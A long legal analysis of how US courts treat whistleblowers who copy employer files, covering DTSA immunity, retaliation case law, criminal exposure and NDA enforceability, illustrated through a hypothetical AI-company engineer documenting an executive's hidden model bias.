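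Menell reads the provision much more broadly. In *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he bases this reading on the problem Congress was trying to fix. Under the old exception, an employee had to justify how she got the information, and some courts also made her show that it was relevant. Lay people could not make those judgments safely, so they kept quiet. Congress replaced that balancing with a simple procedure that lets employees share company documents with their lawyers in confidence. If a company could sue over the copying, the old uncertainty would return. Menell also quotes Grassley's promise that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft when responsibly exposing misconduct". Theft involves taking, so the remark suggests that Grassley, one of the sponsors, was thinking about how employees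 get documents as well as how they disclose them.

The committee's report poses a problem for this argument, but a smaller one than employers suggest. The report excludes unlawful access from the immunity. An employee who guesses a colleague's password to open a file has accessed it unlawfully, but one who copies a file her job entitles her to open has not obviously done so.

The Ohio court dealt with the point at some length. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm with access to FirstEnergy's files. The companies alleged that he downloaded 57 of them after Clearsulting dismissed him, including some unrelated to his work. They argued that the immunity covered his disclosure but left them free to sue over the acquisition. Calabrese rejected this in three steps:

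- Acquiring a secret is misappropriation only if the person used "improper means", and the statute's definition of that term does not mention exceeding one's authorised access.
- The definition does mention breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, but Pircio had disclosed the files only to his lawyer and, through the lawyer, to the government, and the statute permits that.
- Paragraph (b)(5) speaks of "unauthorized means", a different phrase from "improper means". It preserves claims under other laws, such as the federal statute on computer hacking, and takes nothing away from the immunity itself.

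He added that the companies' reading would be "potentially nonsensical", because it would make a whistleblower immune for giving a secret to the government but liable for obtaining it.

This is the best ruling a whistleblower has on copying, but it has weaknesses. The definition says that improper means "includes" theft, bribery and other acts, and "includes" normally introduces examples, so a judge could add misuse of access to the list. Calabrese also pointed out that the complaint never used the word "theft", which the next company's lawyers will use. The narrow reading also makes some sense, because a person can tell a lawyer what she has read without copying anything. That would work tolerably well for a two-line instruction from an executive, but not for 600 preference pairs, which nobody can recite from memory.

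Other rulings are less helpful. In *Softketeers v. Regal West* (2020), a California court let a misappropriation claim proceed despite the immunity, but the defending side had conceded that the claim was properly stated, and the court did not explain the immunity's scope. In a 2024 case that LexBlog describes, the company StimLabs asked for an emergency order against a former employee named Griffiths. The judge refused because there was no evidence that she had opened the files "for any purpose other than to do her job". That reasoning protects the engineer's first look at the preference data, but not a copy on her private drive, because keeping one there is not part of her job. The judge also declined to dismiss the suit against Griffiths.

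### The rulings

The table lists the six main disputes in which a federal court has ruled on the immunity. All the rulings come from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other judges.

| Case | Material | Recipient | Result on the immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unum v. Loftus* (2016) | Boxes, shopping bags and a briefcase of papers; a laptop, later returned | His lawyer | Court refused to dismiss the claim and ordered him to hand over the papers |
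| *Christian v. Lannett* (2018) | Over 22,000 pages | Her lawyer, who produced them to Lannett in the lawsuit | Court applied the immunity and dismissed the claim |
| *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor* (2018) | Dozens of documents sent to a personal email account; photographs | A state agency | Court refused to dismiss the claim |
| *Argos v. Young* (2019) | Printed and photographed documents; recordings | His lawyer | Court refused to dismiss the claim |
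| *Garcia v. Vertical Screen* (2020) | Documents sent to a personal email account | Unclear from the early court papers | Court refused to dismiss the claim; litigation continued into 2022 |
| *FirstEnergy v. Pircio* (2021) | 57 files | His lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Court applied the immunity and dismissed the claim |

In the four refusals, the judges held only that they could not yet tell whether the immunity applied.

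The amount of material does not explain the results, since the employee with more than 22,000 pages won and Bodor, who had taken dozens of documents, did not. Employers can also sue over small quantities. ArentFox Schiff's *DTSA Statute of Limitations and Reasonable Diligence* describes a case in which the cookie chain Insomnia accused Gibson, a former shop manager, of keeping 43 pages of financial forecasts. Gibson challenged the claim on other grounds, and the court let it go ahead.

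Whether the material is relevant to the alleged wrongdoing seems to matter more. Young, who worked for the concrete company Argos, had secretly printed documents, photographed emails and recorded conversations. In 2013 he filed a whistleblower suit accusing Argos of fixing prices. The federal and state governments investigated but declined to take up the claims, and his lawyer moved to drop the suit in 2016. Argos fired him, he joined a competitor, and two years later Argos sued them both. According to Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020), the judge refused to apply the immunity because Argos alleged that much of what he took had nothing to do with price fixing.

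Berman Fink Van Horn considers the ruling sound on that record, but also sees a danger that the protection against retaliatory lawsuits will largely disappear if an employer can defeat the immunity merely by alleging that some documents were irrelevant. Almost anyone who copies files in a hurry will pick up something irrelevant. This is a reason for the engineer to take a few messages rather than two million training examples, most of which have nothing to do with the chief executive.

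The Christian ruling is weaker support than the number of pages involved suggests. According to Mintz's *District Court Grants Protection under DTSA Whistleblower Immunity for First Time* (2018), the former employee kept the documents after Lannett dismissed her and gave them to her lawyer, who produced them in the discrimination case. She was answering a discovery order, and Foley & Lardner suggests that Lannett would have been better off not calling this misappropriation. The Ohio court gave the decision little weight because of that order and because she had taken the documents before the DTSA existed. Pircio is therefore the only person in the table who won after taking files on his own initiative and having them passed to the government.

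### Why an immune whistleblower can still face discovery

A federal lawsuit begins with a complaint, which sets out the company's accusations. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes the accusations are true and decides whether they would make the defendant liable, generally considering only the complaint and the documents it relies on. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, a slow and expensive stage in which each side can demand documents and sworn testimony from the other.

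Courts treat the DTSA immunity as an affirmative defence, which means the defendant has to prove the facts it depends on. The engineer would have to show that she gave the files only to a lawyer or an official, in confidence, and for the permitted purpose. The company has no reason to put those facts in its complaint, so when she asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge sees an accusation that she took trade secrets but nothing about why she took them.

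This happened to Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum. A few days after the company's lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation in September 2016, cameras filmed him carrying documents out of the building. He said he had given them to his lawyer to check whether Unum was complying with a settlement with its regulators. The judge said that there had been no discovery on what the documents were, that Loftus had filed no whistleblower suit, and that the complaint did not show whether he had given everything to his lawyer or planned some other use.

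The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver all the documents to the court, destroy every copy, and state under oath whether they had given any to a third party and in what circumstances, according to Menell's post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Loftus could not pass documents to anyone else, presumably including the government, without the court's permission. Menell objects that this gave Unum advance notice that it might be investigated. Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act start under seal so that the target doesn't know about them. The docket at PacerMonitor shows that the case closed on 24 February 2017, eleven weeks after the order, which left little time for the discovery that the judge had found missing.

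Menell argues that it was a mistake to treat the immunity as an ordinary defence. He compares it to the qualified immunity of police officers. The Supreme Court called that an "immunity from suit" in *Saucier v. Katz* (2001) and wanted judges to resolve it as early as possible. Under Menell's approach, an employee would swear that she had disclosed the documents only to a lawyer or an official, and only to report or investigate a violation. The employer would then lose unless it produced concrete evidence that this was false.

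Kitts (2016), a whistleblower's lawyer, disagrees. *Defend Trade Secrets Act litigation in federal courts* sides with the Unum judge on the procedure and adds that there is never a reason to carry out boxes and shopping bags full of documents. Menell's comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because a police officer has to plead qualified immunity as a defence too, and a court can decide an affirmative defence early. Menell's proposal about sworn statements addresses the practical problem better than the argument over whether to call the provision an immunity or an affirmative defence.

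Pircio did get an early decision, apparently because of an oversight by the other side. Clearsulting had written to him demanding that he delete the files, and his lawyer replied that he had shared them only with counsel and, through counsel, with government officials. The companies attached this reply to their own complaint. Calabrese agreed that the immunity is an affirmative defence, but found that the companies' own papers established it. The companies could only suggest that discovery might contradict the letter, and he held that speculation was not enough. The ordinary rules on dismissing a case thus gave Pircio, in effect, what Menell had asked for. A company that has read the opinion can avoid this result by leaving such a letter out of its complaint.

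IPWatchdog advises companies to be "first to court" because whoever sues first writes the account that the judge has to work from. In Christian, the employee had sued first, and the court already had her explanation of why the documents were with her lawyer. Foley & Lardner, discussing Unum, points out another option for an employee whom the company sues first. She can file an answer that sets out the facts supporting the immunity and then move for judgment on the pleadings, which lets the judge consider her account as well as the company's. The motion still fails if the company disputes the facts.

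These disputes can last years. Garcia sued Vertical Screen in 2019 over his dismissal, and the company accused him of taking trade secrets. In May 2020 the judge refused to apply the immunity because the filings did not establish which documents he had taken, whether they had gone to his lawyer, or whether he had meant to investigate unlawful conduct. The court was still issuing opinions in the case 22 months later (*Garcia v. Vertical Screen*, 2022).

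A company may also ask for a seizure order without telling the defendant. The DTSA allows this only in extraordinary circumstances, for example if the person is about to flee the country or reveal the secret, and only where an ordinary court order would not work. The company must also be likely to prove that the person used improper means. A seizure order is unlikely against an engineer who has given a few messages to her lawyer, and more plausible against one who has a two-terabyte checkpoint on a drive at home. The company has three years to bring a claim, so a whistleblower who hears nothing for a year can't assume that the matter is over.

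### Claims outside trade secret law

The immunity blocks liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law", but a company can still sue over the same files under other laws. Ogletree Deakins, a firm that represents employers, lists breach of contract, conversion, interference with business relationships and breach of an employee's duty of loyalty as possible claims. It also warns that the employer generally has to prove harm and damages. If only a lawyer and an investigator saw the files, the company may struggle to show a loss other than the investigation.

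Conversion means wrongfully taking control of someone else's property. In Unum, the judge thought the company would probably win on this claim because Loftus had taken its documents. The claim fits paper originals better than digital copies, because copying leaves the owner with everything it had before.

Computer-access claims rest mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. One survived a motion to dismiss in Bodor, where the employee had allegedly taken a laptop without permission and forwarded confidential information to her own email account. Pircio defeated a similar claim because the appeals court that covers Ohio limits the Act to hacking and similar intrusions, and Clearsulting admitted that he was not a hacker. Three months later, the Supreme Court read the Act similarly narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that it does not cover people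 who misuse information they are entitled to obtain. That decision makes such a claim against the engineer weak, as long as she uses only the systems she can lawfully access with her account.

The notice rule helped Pircio on the contract claim. His employment agreement incorporated § 1833(b), so Calabrese held that Clearsulting could not use the agreement to punish conduct the statute protected. An employer that copies the statutory text into its contracts to preserve its right to exemplary damages may therefore give up part of its contract claim. An employer can also satisfy the notice rule by merely referring to a policy document, which might not have the same effect. Calabrese left open any breach that the statute does not cover and dismissed the remaining state-law claims but allowed the companies to refile them in an Ohio court.

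### The criminal offence

The text of the immunity mentions only disclosure, so it does not clearly protect a person from prosecution for copying under § 1832, which also covers attempts and conspiracies. Most whistleblowers are protected instead by the requirement that a prosecutor prove a particular state of mind.

The prosecutor must show that the defendant acted knowingly, intended an economic benefit to someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that the offence would injure the owner. A prosecutor might be able to prove the part about injury, because anyone who exposes an executive for secretly biasing a model expects the company to suffer. Intended economic benefit is harder to prove against someone who only reports. A whistleblower award would complicate this a little, but the government pays the award for the report, and giving the trade secret to an investigator doesn't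 make it any more commercially useful.

That changes if the engineer goes to work for a rival. Young's move to a competing concrete company let Argos argue that he had copied the documents for his next employer. A prosecutor could argue the same about an engineer who leaves one AI company for another with training data still on her laptop, even if she copied it only to show a lawyer.

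## How US courts judge whistleblowers who copied company files

Even if the DTSA immunity protects the engineer when she gives a few messages to her lawyer, the company can still fire her for copying them. If she sues for retaliation, the company will say that it fired her for breaking its rules on confidential files and would have fired anyone else who did the same. It may also countersue her for breaching her nondisclosure agreement. Most American whistleblower laws protect reporting but don't mention the documents that support a report, so judges have had to decide when those laws also protect copying files without permission.

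Much of the dispute is over the word "lawful". *Lawful Search* (The Federal Lawyer, 2016) explains that the False Claims Act forbids employers to punish employees for "lawful acts" in support of a fraud case, including investigation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud, also covers only a "lawful act". Neither statute defines the word, and an employer will argue that copying files against company policy isn't lawful.

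Copying files can hurt an employee at two points in the same case. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Matthew Vannoy v. Celanese Corporation* (2011), she must prove under Sarbanes-Oxley that she did something the Act protects, that the company took action against her, and that her protected conduct contributed to that action. If the judge finds the copying unprotected, she can rely only on her report. The company can then still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her for the copying even if she had reported nothing.

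### The Niswander and Quinlan tests

Kathleen Niswander worked for the Cincinnati Insurance Company and had joined a class action that accused it of discriminating against women. She sent her lawyers emails in which she and her supervisors discussed her performance, along with documents from customers' claim files. The company fired her in December 2005 after it learned that she had given her lawyers confidential documents, as Judge Gilman recounted in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008). The federal appeals court that covers Ohio upheld the dismissal. It asked whether her conduct had been reasonable, using six factors that Bloomberg Government's *Self-Help Discovery Carries Serious Risks in Employment Disputes* recommends to employers and their lawyers:

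- how the employee obtained the document
- to whom she gave it
- what it contained, both how confidential it was and how relevant to her claim
- why she handed it over, and in particular whether the other side had asked for it in discovery
- how far the employer's privacy policy reached
- whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy

Relevance decided the case. Niswander admitted that the claim files were not proof of retaliation and that she had sent them to jog her memory of particular incidents. The court considered this admission fatal, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Court Upholds Termination after Privacy Violation During Discrimination Litigation* (2008). It also weakened her position on the last factor, because she could have written herself a note instead. She lost even though she had given the files to her own lawyers, who are usually the safest recipients.

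Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court adopted a looser test in *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010). Joyce Quinlan had worked for the manufacturer Curtiss-Wright for nearly 20 years and ran its human resources department. She believed the company discriminated against her because she was a woman, and she copied more than 1,800 pages from its files, some containing colleagues' personal and financial details. Later she also copied her supervisor's performance appraisal. Her lawyers produced it when they questioned him under oath before the trial, and the company fired her. A jury awarded her $8,691,689 before interest, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court Reinstates Jury Verdict on Retaliation Claim*. An appeals court set the verdict aside, but the state supreme court restored it by five votes to two.

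The court's seven factors overlap with those in Niswander. A judge considers how the employee got the document, what she did with it, what it contained, and whether she broke a clear company policy. The judge also weighs the document's relevance against any disruption to the business, and considers how strong her reason for copying it was and how the ruling would affect the purposes of discrimination law and the rights of both sides. The first factor favours an employee who comes across a document in the ordinary course of her duties, as Quinlan did, and counts against one who rummages through a colleague's files, as Littler explains. Quinlan's lawyers had used the appraisal only in her lawsuit, and it bore directly on her claim because the company had promoted that supervisor over her.

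Quinlan won a large sum, but on narrow grounds. Greco explains that Curtiss-Wright could lawfully have fired her for taking documents, but not for using one in her case, and the jury had found that the company fired her for the use. In dissent, Justice Barry Albin called this a "hair-splitting distinction". He had a point, because a lawyer can't use a document at a deposition unless somebody has taken it first, and a careful employer can choose which of the two reasons to put in the dismissal letter. The majority itself warned that "the risk of self-help is high", since a jury might decide that the taking was the real reason.

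Neither court said how much weight each factor carries. Proskauer's *New Jersey Supreme Court Leaves Employers with Little Protection* (2010) criticized the Quinlan test as too unclear for employers to know whether they could discipline anyone. The test is no clearer for employees, who have to decide what to copy years before a judge applies the factors.

### How much an employee can take

Mary Cafasso was chief scientist at General Dynamics C4 Systems, a defence contractor that she suspected of cheating the government. Shortly before her job ended, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of data, or tens of thousands of pages. The trial judge ruled for the company on her retaliation claim and on its counterclaim for breach of contract, and the company dropped its other five counterclaims, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's docket entry for *Cafasso v. General Dynamics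 C4 Systems, et al* (2009).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the result in 2011. Cafasso had asked it to recognise a public policy exception, under which a court refuses to enforce a confidentiality agreement that would conceal fraud. The judges saw some merit in the exception but did not decide whether to adopt it. They said anyone relying on it would have to show why removing the documents was reasonably necessary to pursue her claim. Cafasso couldn't show that for the files she took, which included communications with the company's lawyers and other firms' trade secrets.

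A court in San Diego had an opportunity to apply that standard in *Erhart v. BofI* (2017). Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the internet bank BofI, suspected wrongdoing, reported it to regulators and sued the bank for retaliation. BofI sued him over the files he had taken. According to JD Supra, he had printed customers' account information and internal audit reports. Judge Cynthia Bashant refused to throw out his whistleblower defences before trial. National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud* quotes her two reasons for allowing some copying: whistleblowers often need documents to support their allegations, and a copy protects against evidence being destroyed before anyone investigates.

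Bashant added that the defence might fail for an employee whose copying was "vast and indiscriminate". Erhart had sworn that he was very careful about what he took, and Bashant left it to a trial to determine whether that was true. He could therefore still use the defence, but she had not ruled that he acted lawfully.

A federal judge in Virginia took the same view in *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), writing that a whistleblower may not "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents" just because they might help (quoted by Proskauer).

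A Labor Department judge relied on the Virginia ruling in 2009 when he dismissed a complaint by Matthew Vannoy, who administered company credit cards at the chemical maker Celanese. Vannoy believed that poorly documented expenses had led Celanese to misstate its accounts and underpay its taxes. In June 2007 he sent 33 confidential documents to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) under a programme that pays for tips. Celanese then found that he had emailed a file with the social security numbers of 1,600 current and former employees to his partner's personal account. It suspended him without pay and fired him in January 2008. The judge held that Sarbanes-Oxley allows for reporting "but not for illegally obtaining documents".

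The department's Administrative Review Board reversed that decision in 2011. In its opinion, the Board explained that Congress had set up reward programmes to obtain non-public information that whistleblowers gather for themselves, and it read Vannoy's allegations with that purpose in mind. It also noted that local police had investigated and that nobody had brought charges. The Board ordered a hearing to decide whether the information was the kind the reward programmes cover and whether the way Vannoy had transferred it was protected.

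Orrick's *SOX Gone Wild* reports that Vannoy won in July 2013, after that hearing. According to the Employment Law Group, the judge found that removing the files was neither unlawful nor a valid reason to fire him. On this view, an employee can break company policy without acting unlawfully, which counters employers' usual argument about the word "lawful".

This outcome is hard to reconcile with Niswander's. Both employees took other people's private information, and the judge who first dismissed Vannoy's complaint had found that some of the data on his discs never went to the IRS. The best explanation is probably that his documents concerned the expenses he was reporting, while hers were not evidence of retaliation. But the Labor Department may also be friendlier to whistleblowers than the federal courts, which don't have to follow its rulings.

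The engineer's 600 preference pairs are easier to defend than the eleven gigabytes Cafasso took, because each pair is part of the conduct the engineer would report. The two-terabyte checkpoint is about 180 times the size of what Cafasso took. Size is a crude measure, since nobody can copy only the biased part of a model, but a judge who has read *Cafasso* will want to know why the engineer needed the checkpoint.

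### Where the copies go

Bashant considered separately what Erhart had done with his copies. The bank could not sue him for reasonably reporting suspected violations to regulators. In a passage that Courthouse News quotes, she reasoned that if a law lets employees give documents to the government, an employer can't make them pay damages for doing so. BofI had argued that Erhart wanted to help short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, but she did not reject his defence on that ground.

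Erhart had also emailed his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers and downloaded documents onto his girlfriend's computer. Judge Bashant left a jury to decide whether these acts were reasonably necessary to support his allegations, according to Outten & Golden's *Erhart v. Botfl Holding, Inc* (2017). Keeping a backup in a relative's email account lets the employer point to a recipient who has no part in any investigation, even if the account is a natural place for one.

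Erhart denied giving anything to journalists, but he would have no whistleblower defence if he had. Money Laundering News' *Bank Whistleblower Suits Highlight Limits of Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2017) quotes Bashant's statement that "leaks to the media are not protected" under the laws Erhart cited. The Illinois court in *UL v. Callington* took the same view in 2025. Bashant also treated Erhart's lawsuit as a disclosure, because his public complaint quoted the bank's confidential information. He could defend quoting it only if the details were reasonably necessary to his case, which is another reason to file the sensitive parts of a complaint under seal.

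Courts have fairly consistently protected disclosure to the government. In *Grandeau v. Cancer Treatment Centers of America*, a woman in charge of her employer's records gave documents to the government in response to a subpoena without telling her employer. The court rejected the employer's counterclaim for breach of confidentiality, according to The Federal Lawyer. In *Cieszynski v. LifeWatch* (2016), a court in Illinois dismissed a similar counterclaim over patients' information, according to Crowell & Moring's *Whistleblower Rebuffs Counterclaim for Disclosing Confidential Information* (2016). The firm said such counterclaims had become more common and expected the trend to continue until courts clearly define which documents a whistleblower can take.

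Some documents are risky for the engineer to share even with her own lawyer. Ben Ferris, the chief compliance officer of the company Alutiiq, took nine documents protected by legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications between a client and its lawyers confidential, and used them in his lawsuit. The judge found that Ferris had deliberately disobeyed the norms of litigation and imposed a financial sanction, but did not dismiss the case, according to Proskauer. The engineer could easily face the same problem, since an executive who orders a hidden bias may well have copied the company's lawyers on the messages. She would be wise to tell her own lawyer that such messages exist before handing them over.

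An employee can also damage her case by deleting files or messages. The *Erhart Order* (2016) records that Erhart told the court he had erased some files and emails from his work laptop after giving documents to a banking regulator, to make it harder for BofI to follow the trail. A deletion like this lets the employer argue that the employee had something to hide. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by a software engineer who said his employer had fired him for reporting a serious cybersecurity flaw. The suit was dismissed because he had failed to preserve Signal messages and had given inconsistent explanations of what happened to them, so the court never decided whether his report was accurate. He and his lawyer also had to pay more than $150,000, according to The Employer Handbook's *This Retaliation Lawsuit Got Deleted. Literally* (2025).

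### When copying leads to criminal charges

Ivonne Saavedra was a clerk for a school board in North Bergen, New Jersey. In 2009 she sued the board for discrimination and retaliation, complaining mainly about her pay and working conditions. The board's lawyers asked for any confidential papers she held, so her lawyer gave them several hundred of the board's documents. The board told the county prosecutor, and a grand jury charged her with theft and official misconduct. Prosecutors said she had taken 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals.

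In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra* (2015), Saavedra argued that *Quinlan* gave employees a right to take documents for a discrimination case. Six of the seven New Jersey Supreme Court justices disagreed and let the charges stand. They explained that *Quinlan* concerned only whether an employer may punish an employee and had no bearing on criminal law. An employee in New Jersey can therefore win a retaliation case over a document and still face prosecution for taking it.

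The majority left Saavedra a defence. Under New Jersey law, someone who honestly believes she has a right to take something is not guilty of stealing it, even if she knows it belongs to someone else. Saavedra could argue this "claim of right" to a jury, which could consider what the documents contained, how she got access, how widely she shared them and why she had not requested them in discovery instead. An employee who gets a lawyer's written advice before copying anything would find it much easier to prove an honest belief.

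Albin, who had worried in 2010 that the majority was rewarding employee theft, dissented again and would have dismissed the indictment. He objected that the prosecutor had stopped the witness from answering a grand juror's question about what Saavedra did with the documents. He also repeated his 2010 complaint that the Quinlan test gives a reasonable person no way to know in advance which conduct is lawful.

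The charges in this case would be harder to bring against the engineer. Official misconduct applies only to public servants, and the theft charge required a purpose to deprive the owner of its property. The prosecutors met that requirement with the 69 originals, whose removal left gaps in the board's files. Copying a digital message leaves the original in place. Prosecutors who wanted to charge her would more likely use trade secret law or computer access laws.

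### Computer access after Van Buren

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed "authorized access". They argued that he had exceeded his access because his purpose was improper. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer, such as files, folders or databases, that are off limits to them.

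Justice Amy Coney Barrett called the test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", as quoted by SCOTUSblog, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a given area, whatever her motive. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split Over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) reads the decision the same way. The engineer is therefore authorized to open the training files with her own account, even if she already intends to copy them for a lawyer. She is not authorized to read the executive's mailbox with a password borrowed from a colleague.

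A folder is harder to classify when an employee can open it but a written policy forbids her to. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* points out that the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies count too. Until a court settles this, it is safer for an employee to assume that a clear written prohibition might count.

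An employee who enters an area without permission can also lose her protection from dismissal. In *Brown Jordan International v. Carmicle* (2017), an employee used a universal password to open colleagues' email accounts, which had no passwords of their own. He found what he considered evidence of wrongdoing and reported it inside the company. The resulting investigation turned to how he had obtained the evidence, the company fired him, and the courts upheld the dismissal, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative.

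State law can be stricter than the federal Act. California Penal Code section 502 covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" data. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that this can apply to a person who logs in with a valid password and then misuses what she finds. The Supreme Court later rejected a similar theory for the federal Act. Section 502 exempts acts reasonably necessary to an employee's work. That covers the engineer when she checks the preference data, but a company would deny that it covers a copy made for her lawyer.

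A Missouri case shows how an employer can use such a law in an ordinary workplace dispute. Jonn Gibson, the former manager whom the cookie chain Insomnia accused of keeping financial records, had joined a suit over unpaid overtime. In July 2025 a federal judge let Insomnia pursue counterclaims for trade secret misappropriation, breach of a nondisclosure agreement and tampering with computer data (Bloomberg Law, *Insomnia Cookies Advances Most Counterclaims in Manager Wage Row*, 2025). The judge rejected only a claim for misappropriating confidential information.

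Gibson had produced the records in discovery, much as Saavedra's lawyer had. Insomnia did not allege that he had used the data, but the judge could infer from its allegations that he had opened the documents without authorisation, according to ArentFox Schiff. The ruling came early in the case, so Gibson could still disprove that inference. An employee who copies files for a lawsuit should therefore expect her employer to learn of it through the lawsuit, and should be able to explain from the start how she got access.

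### Where the rulings agree and conflict

The employees who did best had opened the files in the course of their work, chosen documents that bore on the suspected violation, and given them only to a lawyer or the government. None of these precautions is enough alone. Niswander gave documents to her lawyers but lost because the documents weren't relevant. Carmicle may have found relevant evidence, but he had no legitimate reason to be in the accounts where he found it. Vannoy and Erhart were careless with other people's Social Security numbers, yet their cases got further than most lawyers would have told them to expect.

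Judges disagree most sharply about whether employees should copy evidence when a court could order the company to preserve it. Judge Bashant allowed copying partly because a company might destroy the evidence before anyone investigates. The New Jersey Supreme Court said Saavedra could have asked a judge for a preservation order even before she sued. It added that once she had sued, she could have demanded documents through discovery and sought sanctions if the board destroyed any.

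The New Jersey approach works better for someone who already has a lawsuit than for someone who wants to tip off a regulator. An engineer who files a petition to preserve evidence reveals her suspicions to the company. Under the state's rule, she must also show a genuine risk that the evidence will disappear and an obstacle that prevents her from suing at once. Bashant's concern about the destruction of evidence is especially serious for AI models, because a company can quietly fix a model once it hears of a complaint. But a judge who prefers the New Jersey approach would still ask the engineer why she didn't seek an order first.

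Courts have also differed over private information about third parties. Customers' claim files counted against Niswander, and student records led to Saavedra's indictment, but the LifeWatch court protected a whistleblower who had disclosed patients' data. Some AI companies train on real conversations with users, so preference pairs could also contain private details. The engineer could reduce this risk by choosing pairs that contain none.

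None of these cases involved files from an AI model, and the relevance of such files may be harder to show. A judge can read a supervisor's appraisal or an expense record and see why it matters. But a single preference pair that rewards a gentler answer about the chief executive looks like ordinary editing. The engineer would have to copy many pairs to show a pattern, and the more she copies, the harder it is to argue that she copied selectively.

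## When a nondisclosure agreement can be enforced against a whistleblower

The company can sue the engineer for breaching the nondisclosure agreement she signed when she joined, even if she misappropriated no trade secret. American courts seldom enforce such agreements against a confidential report to the government, but they are much more willing to enforce them against a leak to the press. Legislators have begun to restrict these agreements at AI companies, but the restrictions concern disclosure and don't mention the copying that usually comes before it.

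### Why a contract is a separate risk

The DTSA immunity in § 1833(b) removes liability under trade secret law but doesn't mention breach of contract. Michael Pircio defeated the contract claim against him because his employment agreement incorporated that section. Without such a clause, an employee needs another reason for a court not to enforce her nondisclosure agreement.

An NDA can also cover information that isn't a trade secret. If the engineer's agreement covers all non-public information about the company's business, the company only has to show that a message revealing an executive's vanity was non-public and that she passed it on without permission. It won't help her to argue that the message is worthless to rivals and therefore fails the statutory definition of a trade secret.

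A whistleblower might break the agreement before she discloses anything. Arnold & Porter suggests that employers check whether their agreements limit the use of confidential information to an employee's job duties, forbid disclosure without written consent, and continue to apply after she leaves. Under the first of these terms, saving messages to a private drive for her lawyer could be a breach. The federal trade secret statute's treatment of such a copy is open to argument, but a contract may prohibit it.

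A broad NDA can deter someone from reporting even if the company didn't intend it to and a court would refuse to enforce it. LawAI points out that a cautious employer may adopt a very broad NDA to be safe, and that few people turn down a job over the hiring paperwork.

### The public-policy defence

A judge can refuse to enforce a contract that would harm an important public interest. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that many courts follow, the judge asks whether a public policy against enforcing the promise clearly outweighs the reasons for enforcing it. Judges look for such a policy mainly in statutes. If a law protects people who report fraud to an agency, a contract that forbids such reports conflicts with that law, and the judge can decline to enforce the contract against them.

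Joshua Callington tried to extend this defence to cover disclosures to the press. He was a compliance auditor at UL, which checks whether its customers meet social responsibility standards, and had carried out more than 120 audits. In September 2023 he contacted a journalist at *The New York Times* without telling UL. That December the newspaper named him as a source in an article about auditors who had failed to detect migrant child labour at their customers' suppliers.

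UL investigated and found that Callington had moved more than 76,000 documents into his own possession, some of them to online storage accounts, and had given the newspaper an unknown number of them. It fired him and sued for misappropriation of trade secrets, breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and conversion. Callington asked the court to strike the complaint under an Oregon law against lawsuits meant to silence people on public matters.

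In August 2025 Judge Andrea Wood agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest but rejected his defence. She reasoned that whistleblower laws protect disclosures to government authorities or in official proceedings, so they establish no public policy in favour of giving an employer's confidential information to a newspaper. According to Arnold & Porter, she acknowledged that whistleblowers "may receive some protection" if they break a confidentiality agreement by going to an appropriate government authority.

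Wood was ruling on an early motion, so UL still had to prove its claims. But her reasoning suggests that a story's importance does not excuse a leak. Even a subject as serious as child labour made no difference, because the statutes did not cover the recipient. The engineer would have the same problem if she gave the executive's messages to a newspaper, however many people use the model.

The number of documents Callington took seems to have mattered less than who received them. The number could have mattered a great deal if he had gone to a labour regulator instead. He had taken roughly 600 documents for every audit he had done, and a judge applying the standard from Mary Cafasso's case would have asked why he reasonably needed them all.

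The defence is also uncertain for an employee who reports to the government but can't name a law that the company broke. The judge would look for a public policy in statutes that mostly protect reports of violations, and might not find one that fits. LawAI notes a similar difficulty with the judge-made rules against dismissals that offend public policy. Even with a lawyer's help, an employee often can't predict whether those rules will protect her.

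### The SEC's rule on agreements that impede reporting

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report, or threatening to enforce one, counts as impeding. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the rule applies whether or not the agreement stopped anyone from reporting. A company can therefore break the rule with a badly worded agreement that it has never used against anyone.

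By December 2025 the SEC had brought 34 enforcement actions over agreements that did not explicitly allow people to report possible violations to it, according to Arnold & Porter. That is an average of fewer than three a year since the SEC adopted the rule behind these actions in 2011. The targets included both public and private companies, which matters for AI developers that are not publicly traded. The Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission have similar provisions in their whistleblower programmes.

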